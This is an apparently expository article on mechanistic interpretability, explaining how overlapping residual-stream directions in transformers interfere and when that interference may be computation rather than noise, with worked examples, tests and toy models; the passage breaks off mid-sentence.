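# Interference between residual stream directions as a way of computing in neural networks

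## The residual stream, features and interference

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind today's large language models. It splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), represents each token as a vector (a list of numbers), and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer adds its output to each token's vector, and researchers call this running total the residual stream. Many parts of the network add to the same total, so a vector from one part can strengthen or cancel a vector from another. Interference is the resulting effect on later parts of the network that use the total.

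Most of what is known about interference comes from mechanistic interpretability, a field that examines a network's internal numbers to try to work out how it produces its output. The field has mostly treated interference as noise, an unwanted side effect of storing a lot of information in little space. But some networks appear to compute with it, reaching the right answer because certain vectors add up and others cancel.

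### What a layer adds

The standard description comes from Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Each layer reads the residual stream through a learned matrix, does some work on what it has read, and adds the result back through another matrix. Most transformer layers have two parts, an attention block and a multilayer perceptron (MLP). If $x_l$ is the residual stream at one token position before layer $l$, then

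$$x_{l+1} = x_l + a_l + m_l$$

where $a_l$ is the vector that the attention block adds and $m_l$ the vector that the MLP adds. The usual word for such an added vector is a write. In the common design the MLP runs second, so its input is $x_l + a_l$. Applying the equation over and over gives a plain sum, which Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write out in full: the final vector equals the starting vector for the token plus every attention write and every MLP write along the way. The sum leaves out layer normalisation, a step that rescales the stream before each read. For any one input this comes close to multiplying by a constant, so it changes the size of the contributions and leaves the additive picture standing.

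Layers can only add to the residual stream, not overwrite it. Elhage and colleagues write that information stays in the stream "unless another layer actively deletes it", and a layer can delete a vector only by adding its negative.

An attention block consists of several attention heads, which move information between token positions. Each head computes a query, a key and a value from the vector at each position. It then scores pairs of positions by taking the dot product of one position's query with the other's key (the sum of the products of matching entries). A function called softmax turns the scores for each query into positive weights that sum to one. The head averages the values with these weights and projects the result back into the stream at the query's position. The heads in a layer run in parallel and their outputs add, so $a_l$ is itself a sum of separate writes.

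An MLP works on one position at a time. In its classic form it computes

$$m = W_2\,\sigma(W_1 x + b_1) + b_2$$

Each row of $W_1$ belongs to one neuron and determines what that neuron responds to. The function $\sigma$ is nonlinear; the simplest choice, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of $W_2$ is the vector that one neuron contributes, so a neuron adds its activation times a fixed vector (Shone and Dunlap, 2026, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*). Many current models use gated MLPs, which multiply two readings of the stream together, and their activations can be strongly negative. For example, one neuron in the language model Llama 3.1 promotes the token "John" by adding a negative multiple of its vector (Shone and Dunlap, 2026, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*).

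After the last layer, the model multiplies the final vector by an unembedding matrix, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. The dot product of the final vector with a token's row is that token's logit, the score that softmax turns into a probability. Because the dot product with a sum is the sum of the dot products, each logit splits exactly into one contribution per component, apart from the final rescaling. For example, if one head contributes +3 to the logit for "Paris" and a later MLP contributes −2, they add up to +1, and the two larger contributions can't be recovered from the output alone.

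### Features, directions and superposition

A transformer's MLP neurons all have to communicate with later layers through the same vector, the residual stream. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones, but a single MLP typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues calculate that halfway up a 50-layer transformer, the neurons in earlier layers outnumber the dimensions by about a hundred to one.

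How a network organises that vector is an empirical matter, and the most widely used answer is the linear representation hypothesis. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents and uses, such as "this text is in French". Under the hypothesis each feature $i$ has its own direction $w_i$ in the space of possible vectors, and the activation is a weighted sum:

$$h \approx f_1 w_1 + f_2 w_2 + \dots + f_d w_d$$

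Here $f_i$ is how strongly feature $i$ is present. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gives the familiar word-vector example in which "king" minus "man" plus "woman" produces "queen". It adds that the features are almost certainly nonlinear functions of the text. Only the last step, from feature values to the vector, is linear.

That wording conflated two claims, as Chris Olah, who co-wrote the paper, later acknowledged in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024). The first is that every feature is one-dimensional. The second is that features combine by addition and grow stronger by scaling, and Olah regards this as the one that matters. It is also the one that matters for interference, because vectors can cancel only if they add. Barez and colleagues distinguish a strong version of the hypothesis, in which linear features are the best description of every concept,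 from a weak version that covers only some concepts. Because of the counterexamples they cite, they call the hypothesis a useful approximation.

Superposition is the further idea that a network represents more features than it has dimensions. A space of $m$ dimensions has room for only $m$ mutually perpendicular directions, so the extra features have to overlap with others. In high dimensions the overlaps can be very small, but they can't all be zero. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact lower bound. For $d$ directions of length one in $m$ dimensions, the squared dot products between different directions add up to at least $d(d-m)/m$, counting each pair twice.

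For a million directions in 4,096 dimensions, the floor on the typical cosine between any two of them is about 0.016 (for vectors of length one, the cosine equals the dot product). Suppose a hundred other features are active at strength 1, and each overlaps with the feature of interest by that amount. If the signs of the overlaps are random, the total disturbance is around 0.16. If the signs are all the same, it is about 1.6, which is larger than the feature's own value when it is active at strength 1. The arrangement of the overlaps therefore matters at least as much as their size, and training affects that arrangement.

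Superposition in large language models is still a hypothesis, and researchers raised new doubts about it in 2026. The original evidence was polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated things. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that researchers misread the best-known cases and that ordinary generalisation explains most of them. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in the residual stream but none among the neurons. Neither argument rules out interference in the stream, because two directions can overlap even when there are enough dimensions to keep them orthogonal.

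### Reading one feature in the presence of others

To read feature $i$ from the vector $h$, the simplest method is to take the dot product of $h$ with $w_i$. If all the directions have length one, the result is

$$w_i \cdot h = f_i + \sum_{j \neq i} (w_i \cdot w_j)\, f_j$$

The first term is the value of the feature. The second is interference, to which every other active feature contributes in proportion to its overlap with $w_i$. Shi and colleagues call the two terms signal and cross-talk.

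Two dimensions are enough to show interference. Let $w_1 = (1, 0)$, and let $w_2 = (0.5,\ 0.87)$ for a cosine of 0.5 between them or $w_2 = (-0.5,\ 0.87)$ for a cosine of −0.5. An active feature has the value 1.

| Cosine | Active features | Vector $h$ | Reading of feature 1 | Reading of feature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 only | (1, 0) | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 1 and 2 | (1.5, 0.87) | 1.5 | 1.5 |
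| −0.5 | 1 only | (1, 0) | 1 | −0.5 |
| −0.5 | 1 and 2 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 |

When only feature 1 is active, with a value of 1, the reading of feature 2 should be zero, but it is 0.5 if the cosine is 0.5 and −0.5 if the cosine is −0.5. A ReLU would remove the negative error and leave the positive one. When both features are active, each raises the other's reading at a cosine of 0.5, which is constructive interference, and lowers it at −0.5, which is destructive interference, or cancellation. Cancellation can be complete. If feature 1 has the value 1, feature 2 has the value 2 and the cosine is −0.5, the reading of feature 1 is $1 - 0.5 \times 2 = 0$, even though feature 1 is present in the stream.

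The length of $h$ changes as well. Two vectors of length one add up to a vector of length 1.41 if they are perpendicular, 1.73 if their cosine similarity is 0.5, and 1 if it is −0.5.

Interference also depends on the direction used to read a feature. In the case with cosine 0.5, reading along $(1, -0.58)$ instead of $w_1$ gives exactly $f_1$, whatever feature 2 does, because that direction is perpendicular to $w_2$. This stops working once there are more features than dimensions. Shi and colleagues consider three directions in a plane at 120 degrees to each other, so that every pair has a cosine of −0.5. When all three features are equally active, the vectors sum to zero, and no readout of any kind can distinguish this state from one in which no feature is active.

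The same arithmetic applies if the vectors are the writes of two components instead of two features. In a transformer, the reader can be a neuron's row in $W_1$, the matrix that produces a head's query, or a token's unembedding row. The "Paris" example above was this kind of cancellation, and the reading was a logit.

### Feature dictionaries

Researchers don't know the directions $w_i$ in a trained language model in advance, so they estimate them, most often with a sparse autoencoder (SAE). An SAE is a small separate network that turns an activation from the model into a long list of feature values, then rebuilds the activation as the sum of one learned direction per feature, each scaled by its value. Training penalises both reconstruction error and feature activity, so that only a few features are active at a time. Anthropic trained an SAE with 13 million features and suspected that the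 model had many more.

An SAE describes what is in a vector at one place, but not how an MLP turned one vector into another. In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) explain that this step is hard to follow with SAE features because each feature is typically a combination of a great many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity. They therefore used transcoders, which resemble SAEs but learn to predict an MLP's output from its input. A later variety, the cross-layer transcoder, lets a feature read at one layer contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones.

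### A cost, or a way to compute

The usual view of interference, as an unwanted side effect of compression, goes back to "Toy Models of Superposition" (2022). Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to compress a list of feature values into fewer dimensions and then recover it. They explained the results as a tradeoff in which representing one more feature lowers the network's error but adds interference, which raises it. When features are rarely active, they seldom interfere, and a nonlinearity can filter out much of the interference that remains, so representing more features lowers the error overall. On this account, a network with superposition is a noisy imitation of a larger network that has the same features and no interference.

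Recent work often defines interference as useless or harmful. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, study "interference weights", connections that arise between features because everything has to pass through the narrow residual stream. They define these connections as "either irrelevant or harmful" to the model's behaviour. If that were true of all interference, anyone who could identify it could remove it and have a cleaner network that works at least as well, but if the network relies on some of it, removing it all would damage the network's behaviour.

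Two findings give reason to take the second possibility seriously. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained small networks to compress lists of the words that occur together in passages of text. They found arrangements in which overlap helps. For example, "December" contributes to the reconstruction of "Christmas" because the two words tend to occur together. Cancellation is common in full-sized language models. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) reports that in five of seven model families, the vectors that adjacent layers write to the residual stream have an average cosine similarity of about −0.2.

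An average cosine can't show whether training ever favours overlapping directions because adding and cancelling along them helps with the task. The paper that reported the average of −0.2 suggests that layers write candidate features and the following layers remove the unsuitable ones, but it doesn't test this. *Closed Gates Leak* (2026) finds a much simpler mechanism in gated models, where neurons with closed gates still let through a slightly negative signal that damps what the previous layer wrote.

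## How to tell interference that computes from interference that is noise

Two directions can overlap without affecting what the network computes. Suppose a network represents "this text is in French" and "this text is Python code" along directions with a cosine of 0.3. On an ordinary French text, the reading of the Python feature is 0.3 instead of 0, and a simple threshold removes this error. If French texts never contain Python, the overlap has no further effect. In a French programming tutorial, though, both features are active, and each raises the other's reading from 1 to 1.3. This is realised interference, and it depends on the data as well as on the directions.

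Realised interference is useful if it makes the network better at its task. The overlap between "December" and "Christmas" in Prieto and colleagues' networks does this. It's hard to think of a task that the extra 0.3 in the French tutorial would help with.

*Spectral Superposition* (2026) makes a related distinction between incidental interference and structural interference, in which a model makes concepts interfere because they are related. In its example, the features of a hand game interfere with each other, and so do those of a coin, but the two groups are orthogonal to each other. This structure suggests that training shaped the overlap, but it doesn't show that the overlap helps.

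Interference is deliberate if training produced it because it serves the network's task. "Deliberate" doesn't imply intention here. Gradient descent changes the weights in whatever way lowers the loss, and an overlap that lowers the loss tends to stay. It is hard to show that training produced interference for this reason, because interference can also be a by-product that is learned and regular but useless. The sound of a heartbeat is a similar by-product. It develops along with the heart and speeds up with exercise, but hearts evolved to pump blood.

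### Effective interference

Most measures of interference look only at the angle between directions. Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, add how the features behave on real data. For two features $i$ and $j$ in a feature dictionary, they define the effective interference as

$$I_{ij} = \rho_{ij}\,\pi_{ij}\,M_{ij}$$

Here $\rho_{ij}$ is the cosine between the two directions, $\pi_{ij}$ is the fraction of inputs on which both features are active, and $M_{ij}$ is the average product of their values on those inputs.

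The formula comes from the squared length of the sum of two active features, which is $z_i^2 + z_j^2 + 2\rho_{ij} z_i z_j$ if their values are $z_i$ and $z_j$. Each of the first two terms depends on only one feature, and the third exists only because the features overlap. The average of the third term over all inputs is $2I_{ij}$. The interference is constructive if $I_{ij}$ is positive and destructive if it is negative.

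Two invented pairs show why the factors are worth keeping apart:

| Pair | $\rho$ | $\pi$ | $M$ | $I$ | Average interaction when both are active ($\rho M$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent and weak | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| Rare and strong | 0.2 | 0.001 | 50 | 0.01 | 10 |

In the frequent pair, both features have values of about 0.7 and are active together on one input in ten. In the rare pair, both have values of about 7 and are active together on one input in a thousand, where their interaction is a hundred times larger. The two pairs have the same cosine and the same product $I$. A third pair with a cosine of 0.9 would show much more interference than either on a purely geometric measure, but if its features are never active together, its effective interference is zero.

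Effective interference counts only interactions between features that are both active, so it can be zero even though activating one feature of an overlapping pair makes the reading of the other wrong, as with French and Python above.

### What sparse autoencoders do with overlap

To reconstruct an activation, an SAE first reads the feature values from it. Suppose these values give the best possible reconstruction from the active features, so that the reconstruction error is perpendicular to all the active directions. Reading along a feature's direction then gives that feature's value plus cross-talk from every other active feature, as in the earlier equation for reading a feature. Costa and Tolooshams derive four ways an SAE can handle this cross-talk.

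The most constrained SAE is "tied", meaning it reads and writes each feature along the same direction. If all the directions have length one and nothing else is adjustable, the cross-talk has to be zero. Features that are active together must then be orthogonal if their values vary enough from input to input, but features that are never active together can overlap freely. Costa and Tolooshams prove that a small training step shrinks any overlap between two active features unless their contributions are identical.

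An SAE with a learned bias for each feature can subtract the average cross-talk from the feature's reading, and one with a learned gain can scale the reading down. Suppose a feature has an average value of 2 when active and receives an average of 0.5 in cross-talk, so its reading averages 2.5. A bias of −0.5 brings the average back to 2, and so does a gain of 0.8. Neither corrects for how cross-talk varies between inputs, where it might be 0.1 on one and 1 on another.

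An untied SAE learns separate directions for reading and writing each feature. It can read a feature along a direction perpendicular to the other active features, even if the writing directions overlap, as reading along $(1, -0.58)$ gave the exact value in the earlier two-dimensional example. But the ideal reading direction depends on which features are active, so a fixed direction is only approximately right.

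To see which of these solutions SAEs learn, Costa and Tolooshams trained them on the 768-dimensional residual stream of Pythia-160M, a small language model, after layer 8. Each SAE had 16,384 features, with about 40 active at a time, and trained on 200 million tokens. They tested four popular SAE designs (TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka), each in five versions with different constraints. The table shows the pattern across the designs and the share of variance that the TopK version failed to reconstruct on held-out text.

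| Version | What it can adjust besides the shared directions | Constructive and destructive interference | Variance not reconstructed (TopK) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tied | Nothing | Both sizeable; they largely cancel | 11.8% |
| Tied, with bias | A constant per feature | Balance shifts towards constructive | 8.6% |
| Tied, with gain | A scale per feature | Balance shifts towards constructive | 9.1% |
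| Tied, with both | A constant and a scale | Balance shifts towards constructive | 8.5% |
| Untied | The reading directions | Most constructive of all | 8.3% |

In the untied SAEs, constructive and destructive interference together came to about 40–50% of the reconstruction's energy (its average squared length), and the net contribution was 15–25%. Constructive interference therefore came to roughly a third of the energy and destructive interference to about an eighth. A net figure is most misleading for the tied SAEs, because their large constructive and destructive contributions nearly cancel, particularly in the JumpReLU design.

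The trained SAEs also showed the predicted corrections. Their learned biases were close to the values that would offset the average cross-talk, with a mean discrepancy of 0.04–0.05 in TopK and BatchTopK and 0.11–0.14 in the other two designs. Gains matched their predictions about as well. In the untied SAEs, features that were often strongly active together tended to have written directions with a positive cosine, while the reading direction of one was nearly perpendicular to the written direction of the other.

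During training, the total squared overlap in the dictionary rose, while squared effective interference fell from its peak. This goes against the idea that training simply spreads directions as far apart as possible, because directions became more crowded overall, but less so where the crowding had consequences.

The versions with more constructive interference also reconstruct better, but they have more freedom to fit the data in general, so the comparison doesn't show that the interference is responsible. Costa and Tolooshams stress that the sign of $I$ doesn't show whether interference helps either. Suppose two features point the same way and each contributes 1. Their sum has length 2 and the interaction is constructive. If the activation also has length 2, the reconstruction is perfect, but if it has length 1, the reconstruction is twice as long as it should be. Destructive interference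 can also make a reconstruction right, for instance when contributions of 3 and −2 have to sum to 1.

These figures also describe the SAEs more than they describe Pythia. The activations were the same throughout, but the balance of interference changed with the constraints on the SAE. Even SAEs with the same TopK design, trained from different random starts, produced dictionaries whose features had an average best-match cosine of only 0.55. Effective interference measures how a particular dictionary divides up a vector. Determining whether the network itself computes with interference requires evidence about its training and behaviour.

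### Is it learned, and does it respond to the input?

Four tests help distinguish interference that computes from noise: the training test, the input test, the content test and the removal test. Each rules out a different reason noise might look like computation, but each can mislead.

The training test is whether the interference is absent at initialisation and appears as the network learns. Passing it rules out chance overlap between random weights and patterns that some architectures impose before any learning. Adjacent-layer cancellation passes, for example, since *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* finds it only after a good deal of pretraining.

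Passing this test is weaker evidence than it seems, because training also produces things that the task doesn't call for. One example is massive activations, a handful of values in the residual stream that are thousands of times larger than the typical value. Early layers write them and late layers cancel them. They pass the test because, as *Hidden Dynamics of Massive Activations in Transformer Training* (2025) reports, they are absent at initialisation and develop during training, often peaking early and then declining. But their size has little to do with how well the model performs. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026), Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained a series of language models with 7 billion parameters, changing one setting at a time. Switching off weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights during training, raised the largest activation from 3,818 to 12,275 and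 made the model slightly worse. Training on twice as much text reduced the largest activation to 1,848 and made the model better.

A pattern can grow for reasons that have as much to do with the optimiser as with the task. *Which the Eye Fears* (2026) splits a single training step of AdamW, the standard optimiser, into its parts. In that step, weight decay pushes massive activations down, but the optimiser's accumulated state from earlier steps pushes them up by more. This result covers only one step at one checkpoint, and the accumulated state comes from past gradients of the loss, so it also depends on the task.

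The training test can also miss useful interference. If two directions happen to overlap at initialisation and the overlap helps, training may leave it unchanged.

The input test checks whether the interference changes with the input text, which rules out a fixed offset. A network often needs constants and can build one from two large writes that nearly cancel, but a constant carries no information about the text. The simplest way to run the test is to replace a write with its average over many texts and see whether anything changes downstream.

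Massive activations vary little with the input, which counts against them as interference that computes. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, measured them in LLaMA2-7B across 100 stretches of text. The largest averaged 2,557 with a standard deviation of 141, about 5% of its mean. An activation near the median averaged 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.3, which is larger than its mean.

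The input test is too easy to pass. A component that always returns −0.3 times whatever it reads passes because it responds to every input, but it cancels part of every earlier write without distinguishing between them.

### Does it single out content, and does removing it hurt?

The content test covers that case by checking whether the interference strengthens or cancels particular things and leaves others alone. For example, a later layer that removes a wrong guess should reduce that guess more than it reduces an unrelated vector of the same size.

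Whether interference looks like computation depends on the control it is compared with. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) describes experiments in which a network rebuilt a massive activation after its removal and, at some stages of training, pulled it back when it was too large. This response did not appear specific to massive activations when the controls matched both the size of the change and the magnitude of the activation. It had seemed specific in an earlier comparison because it was stronger than the response to an equal change in a random coordinate, but that coordinate had a much smaller value to begin with. *Closed Gates Leak* found the same problem with adjacent-layer cancellation when it compared a token's own previous write with another token's.

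A negative result from comparing whole writes doesn't rule out selective cancellation, because the comparison averages over everything in each write. A layer could cancel one feature while affecting the write as a whole no differently from any other vector. Detecting this requires testing individual features, which in turn requires a reliable way to find them.

The removal test is the most direct. It measures whether removing the interference makes the loss or task performance worse. This rules out interference that is learned, varied and specific but affects neither. Interference weights would fail this test by Turner and colleagues' definition.

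The result of removing a vector can depend on what replaces it. When Sun, Chen and colleagues set four massive activations in LLaMA2-7B to zero, the model's average accuracy on a set of standard tasks fell from 68.95% to 36.75%. When they set the same activations to their average values instead, accuracy was 68.94%. Using the averages removes only the variation in the activations, while zeroing also removes a constant that the rest of the network relies on, so the zeroing result alone would have looked like evidence that the activations were computing something.

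Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* that when researchers remove attention heads, later components partly compensate, by different amounts on different inputs. Removing a head may therefore have a small effect even if the head plays a large role. They also give an example from neuroscience of the opposite error, where a large effect makes a region seem more necessary than it is. When researchers suddenly silence a certain brain region in zebra finches, the birds' singing breaks down at once, but after permanent damage to the same region it recovers. The sudden intervention disrupts other circuits that can work without the region.

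Even a clean result shows only that the trained network relies on the interference, and another network might do as well without it. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained a model with a normalisation step added to the output of each block. The largest activation fell from 3,818 to 520, and perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was 9.8 instead of 10.1. LLaMA2-7B needs its massive activations, but a similar model that never developed such large ones performs no worse. That makes it doubtful that massive activations exist because they lower the loss.

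Deleting a write also removes its effects that have nothing to do with interference. A narrower experiment would leave the write in place and subtract only its contribution to one reading, the term $(w_i \cdot w_j) f_j$ in the equation for reading a feature. This is straightforward in a small network with known directions but much harder in a language model, where the directions are estimates.

### Two thought experiments

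Imagine first that an early layer always adds 100 along some direction, and a late layer always adds −97. The result is always 3.

Massive activations come close to this. Sun, Canziani and colleagues traced them to block 4 of Llama 2 7B (out of 64, counting attention and MLP blocks separately) and found that block 62 writes nearly the opposite vector. The activations depend mostly on a token's position. Of the 32,000 tokens in the vocabulary, 31,887 produce them when they come first in a text, whatever they mean. The large vector may well do something between those blocks, since attention heads in the middle layers use it as a default place to put attention. But the final cancellation carries no information about the text. It could be called deliberate if clearing the vector away helps the model, but it doesn't work out an answer.

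Now imagine a model that keeps track of quotations. One component adds +1 along a direction for "a quotation is open" once the text contains an opening quotation mark. Another adds −1 along the same direction once a closing mark has followed. For a text with at most one quotation, the reading is:

| Text so far | First write | Second write | Reading | Reading with the second write fixed at its average |
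|---|---|---|---|---|
| No quotation | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.4 |
| Quotation open | +1 | 0 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Quotation closed | +1 | −1 | 0 | 0.6 |

The last column assumes that 40% of positions come after a closed quotation, so the second write averages −0.4. When this average replaces the second write, open and closed quotations give the same reading. The network computes "opened and not yet closed" through the cancellation, which no constant can reproduce.

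Effective interference doesn't separate the two cases. For the quotation writes, the cosine is −1, both writes are active at 40% of positions and the product of their sizes is 1, which gives $I = -0.4$. A pair that adds +1 and −0.4 at every position, and so always leaves 0.6, has a cosine of −1, is active everywhere and has a product of 0.4, which gives −0.4 again. The tests do better:

| Test | Always cancels to a constant | Cancels only after a closing mark |
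|---|---|---|
| Training | Passes if the pair develops in training | Passes if the pair develops in training |
| Input | Fails: averages work just as well | Passes: averages merge two different states |
| Content | Fails: the same thing happens whatever the text | Passes if comparable directions stay as they were |
| Removal | Appears to pass if only one write goes; fails if a constant replaces both | Passes if quotation marks matter to the loss |

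One popular way to run the input test is to scale up the earlier write and see whether the later one opposes it more strongly, but this misleads in the quotation example. The second component responds to the closing mark in the text, not to the first write, so doubling the first write to +2 leaves the second at −1. A component that shrinks everything it reads would oppose the doubled write twice as strongly, so on this experiment alone it would look like the one doing the correcting. Changing the text instead of scaling the write avoids this mistake.

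For the removal test, the example gives a more specific prediction than a rise in loss. Without the second write, the reading after a closed quotation is 1 instead of 0, so the model should predict closing marks where none belong, while its predictions before and inside the quotation should stay the same. Hu and colleagues recommend predicting where an effect should appear and what should stay unchanged, because breaking any of many different mechanisms can raise the loss. If later components compensate, the extra closing marks may never reach the output, but the wrong reading will still be there just after the point where the write was removed.

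## When overlap between stored features hurts and when it helps

Interference is simply an error in the small autoencoders of "Toy Models of Superposition", which compress a list of feature values $x$ into a shorter vector $h$ and then try to recover it:

$$h = Wx, \qquad \hat{x} = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top h + b)$$

Each column $w_i$ of $W$ is the direction of one feature. In the basic training data, each feature is usually zero and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1, independently of the others.

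### How a ReLU filters interference

Suppose only feature 1 is active, with a value of 1, and all directions have length one. Before the ReLU, the reading of feature 2 is the cosine between the two directions plus a bias. If this sum is negative, the ReLU sets it to zero, which is the correct value, so Elhage and colleagues describe negative interference as free when only one feature is active.

Positive interference does some harm, but a negative bias can remove small amounts of it. If the cosine between two unit-length directions is 0.1, a bias of −0.1 reduces the false reading to zero. It also lowers the true reading from 1 to 0.9, which the network offsets by making its directions slightly longer. With a squared length of 1.11 and a bias of −0.11, the true reading is 1 again and the false one is still zero. Weak features still come out too low, because a value of 0.5 gives a reading of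 0.44.

Because negative overlap causes little error, the networks often store features in antipodal pairs, in which two features point in opposite directions along one dimension. The vector is then $h = f_1 - f_2$. If only one feature is active, the network recovers both values perfectly. If both are active, they offset each other, and each reading is wrong by the value of the weaker feature.

How much interference between two features matters depends on how often both are active. Let $q$ be the probability that a feature is active. A network that stores feature 1 and ignores feature 2 has an average squared error of $q/3$, since the square of a random number between 0 and 1 averages one third. A network that stores both as an antipodal pair, with no bias, has an error of $q^2/3$. If each feature is active on 1% of inputs, the pair's error is a hundredth of the error from storing only feature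 1. Without the ReLU this advantage disappears, and a linear network never gains from storing more features than it has dimensions.

With more features to fit in, other shapes appear. Elhage and colleagues trained networks with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, and measured what share of a dimension each feature received. The shares clustered at a few fractions:

| Arrangement | Features | Dimensions | Dimensions per feature |
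|---|---|---|---|
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 3/4 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 2/3 |
| Antipodal pair | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 2/5 |
| Square antiprism | 8 | 3 | 3/8 |

In a toy model by Elhage and colleagues, features form small groups, and the directions within each group are spread out like points on a sphere. Several of these arrangements also solve the physics problem of how electric charges settle on a sphere. Different groups occupy perpendicular spaces, so a feature interferes only with the few others in its group. The researchers suspected that some of this regularity was specific to their toy model.

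They also found a small network that learned to use one neuron to cancel interference from another. The network was trained to output the absolute value of each input, and some of its neurons gave unequal weights to two features. In their illustration, one of these neurons reads feature 1 with a weight of 2 and feature 2 with a weight of −½, then writes to outputs 1 and 2 with weights of ½ and 2. When feature 2 is −1, the neuron's activation is ½, so it contributes the correct 1 to output 2 and a small error of ¼ to output 1. When feature 1 is 1, the activation is 2, so it contributes the correct 1 to output 1 but an error of 4 to output 2. In this case a second neuron also activates and pushes output 2 below zero, and the final ReLU sets it to zero.

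This cancellation depends on the input and is necessary for the network to produce the right answer, but it only removes another neuron's unwanted effects.

### Computing more functions than there are neurons

Recovering stored values involves very little computation. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) studies whether a layer can compute more new features than it has neurons. In its main example, the input has $m$ features, each 0 or 1, with only a few equal to 1 at a time. The layer has to compute the logical AND of every pair.

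One neuron can compute the AND of two features as $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$. The sum inside the ReLU is zero when one feature is active and positive only when both are. 1,000 features form 499,500 pairs, so computing the AND of every pair this way takes 499,500 neurons.

The more efficient construction gives each neuron a random subset of the features. The neuron adds them up and subtracts 1, so it fires when at least two features in its subset are active. Averaging the outputs of all neurons whose subsets include both features A and B indicates whether both are active.

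For example, take 10,000 neurons that each read a random 5% of the 1,000 features. Any two features share about 25 neurons, and the average over those neurons behaves like this:

| Active features | Output of the neurons that read both A and B | Average reading of "A and B" |
|---|---|---|
| A only | 0 | 0 |
| A and B | 1 | 1 |
| A and C | 1 in the one in 20 that also read C, otherwise 0 | 0.05 |
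| C and D | 1 in the one in 400 that also read C and D, otherwise 0 | 0.0025 |
| A, B and C | 2 in the one in 20 that also read C, otherwise 1 | 1.05 |

The small errors are interference, and they stay small only because few features are active. If 40 other features were active, each of the 25 neurons would receive input from about two of them, and the value computed for "A and B" would average about 1.1 even with both A and B absent.

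In this construction, adding features together in one neuron produces both the AND and the errors. The sum is useful for the pair that someone wants to read, but it is noise for every other pair.

Hänni and colleagues prove that the number of neurons needed grows only as a power of the logarithm of $m$, the number of input features, if each feature has its own dimension, and roughly as the square root of $m$ if the inputs are themselves in superposition. Both results describe growth at very large $m$. The proof for separate inputs uses a width proportional to $\log^8 m$, and for 1,000 features $\log^8 m$ is about five million, which is more than the number of pairs of features.

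A reading of 0.05 instead of 0 does little harm if no later computation uses it. But in a deep network, one layer's outputs are the next layer's inputs, and the errors can grow exponentially with depth. Hänni and colleagues therefore require every reading to be within a small distance $\varepsilon$ of the true value on every input. Requiring only that some threshold separate the 0s from the 1s would be too weak, because the gap between them could be so small that no following layer could compute an AND from the readings.

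Hänni and colleagues alternate layers that compute with layers that correct errors. Correction is possible because the true values are always 0 or 1, so a reading of 0.05 should be 0 and a reading of 0.97 should be 1. They show that a correction layer can shrink the interference by a large factor even while the features stay in superposition. With correction, a network can carry out a long sequence of logical steps on $m$ features with a width of roughly $m^{2/3}$ times the square of the number of features active at once, and get all but a negligible fraction of inputs right.

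There is also a limit on how far this can go. Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, consider networks that must compute a chosen list of $m'$ ANDs and keep both inputs and outputs in superposition. There are so many possible lists that specifying one takes on the order of $m' \log m'$ bits. A layer with $n$ neurons has about $n^2$ weights, so if each weight holds a fixed number of bits, $n$ must be at least on the order of

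$$\sqrt{m' \log m'}$$

For a million ANDs, this limit is about 3,700 neurons, up to a constant factor. Hänni and colleagues get smaller numbers without contradicting the limit, because they count only the neurons that hold the ANDs and use a separate readout to pick out each pair. Adler and Shavit also give a construction that comes close to the limit and makes no errors, as long as the number of active features stays below a fixed bound.

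The number of features a layer can store in nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with its width, but the number it can compute grows no faster than about the square of its width. This second limit also holds for networks that make mistakes on some inputs.

Hänni and colleagues also prove that a wide enough layer with random weights already allows a linear readout of every AND, which makes this kind of computation harder to detect. Being able to read "A and B" from a trained network is therefore weak evidence that the network computes it for any purpose. That evidence would fail the training test, because the same readout works before any training.

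### A network that seemed to compute in superposition

Hänni and colleagues built their networks by hand, as did Adler and Shavit. In 2025, Dan Braun and colleagues introduced a small network that appeared to learn this kind of solution through training. It had to compute the ReLU of each of 100 inputs with only 50 neurons.

When inputs were sparse, Braun and colleagues' network had a lower error than the obvious approach, which is to give 50 of the 100 inputs one neuron each and ignore the rest. An ignored input has an average squared error of 1/6 when it is active, because half the time it is negative and the correct output is zero. Averaged over all 100 inputs, the obvious approach has an error of 1/12, or 0.083.

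*Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* (Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues, 2026) traced the improvement to the network's residual connection. The network placed its 100 inputs along random directions in a 1,000-dimensional stream, added the MLP's output, and read the result along the same directions. Random directions overlap slightly, so every reading included some cross-talk from the other inputs. The training targets did not include this cross-talk, so the MLP had to counteract it as well as compute ReLUs.

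Bhagat and colleagues show that this is equivalent to training the MLP by itself on the target

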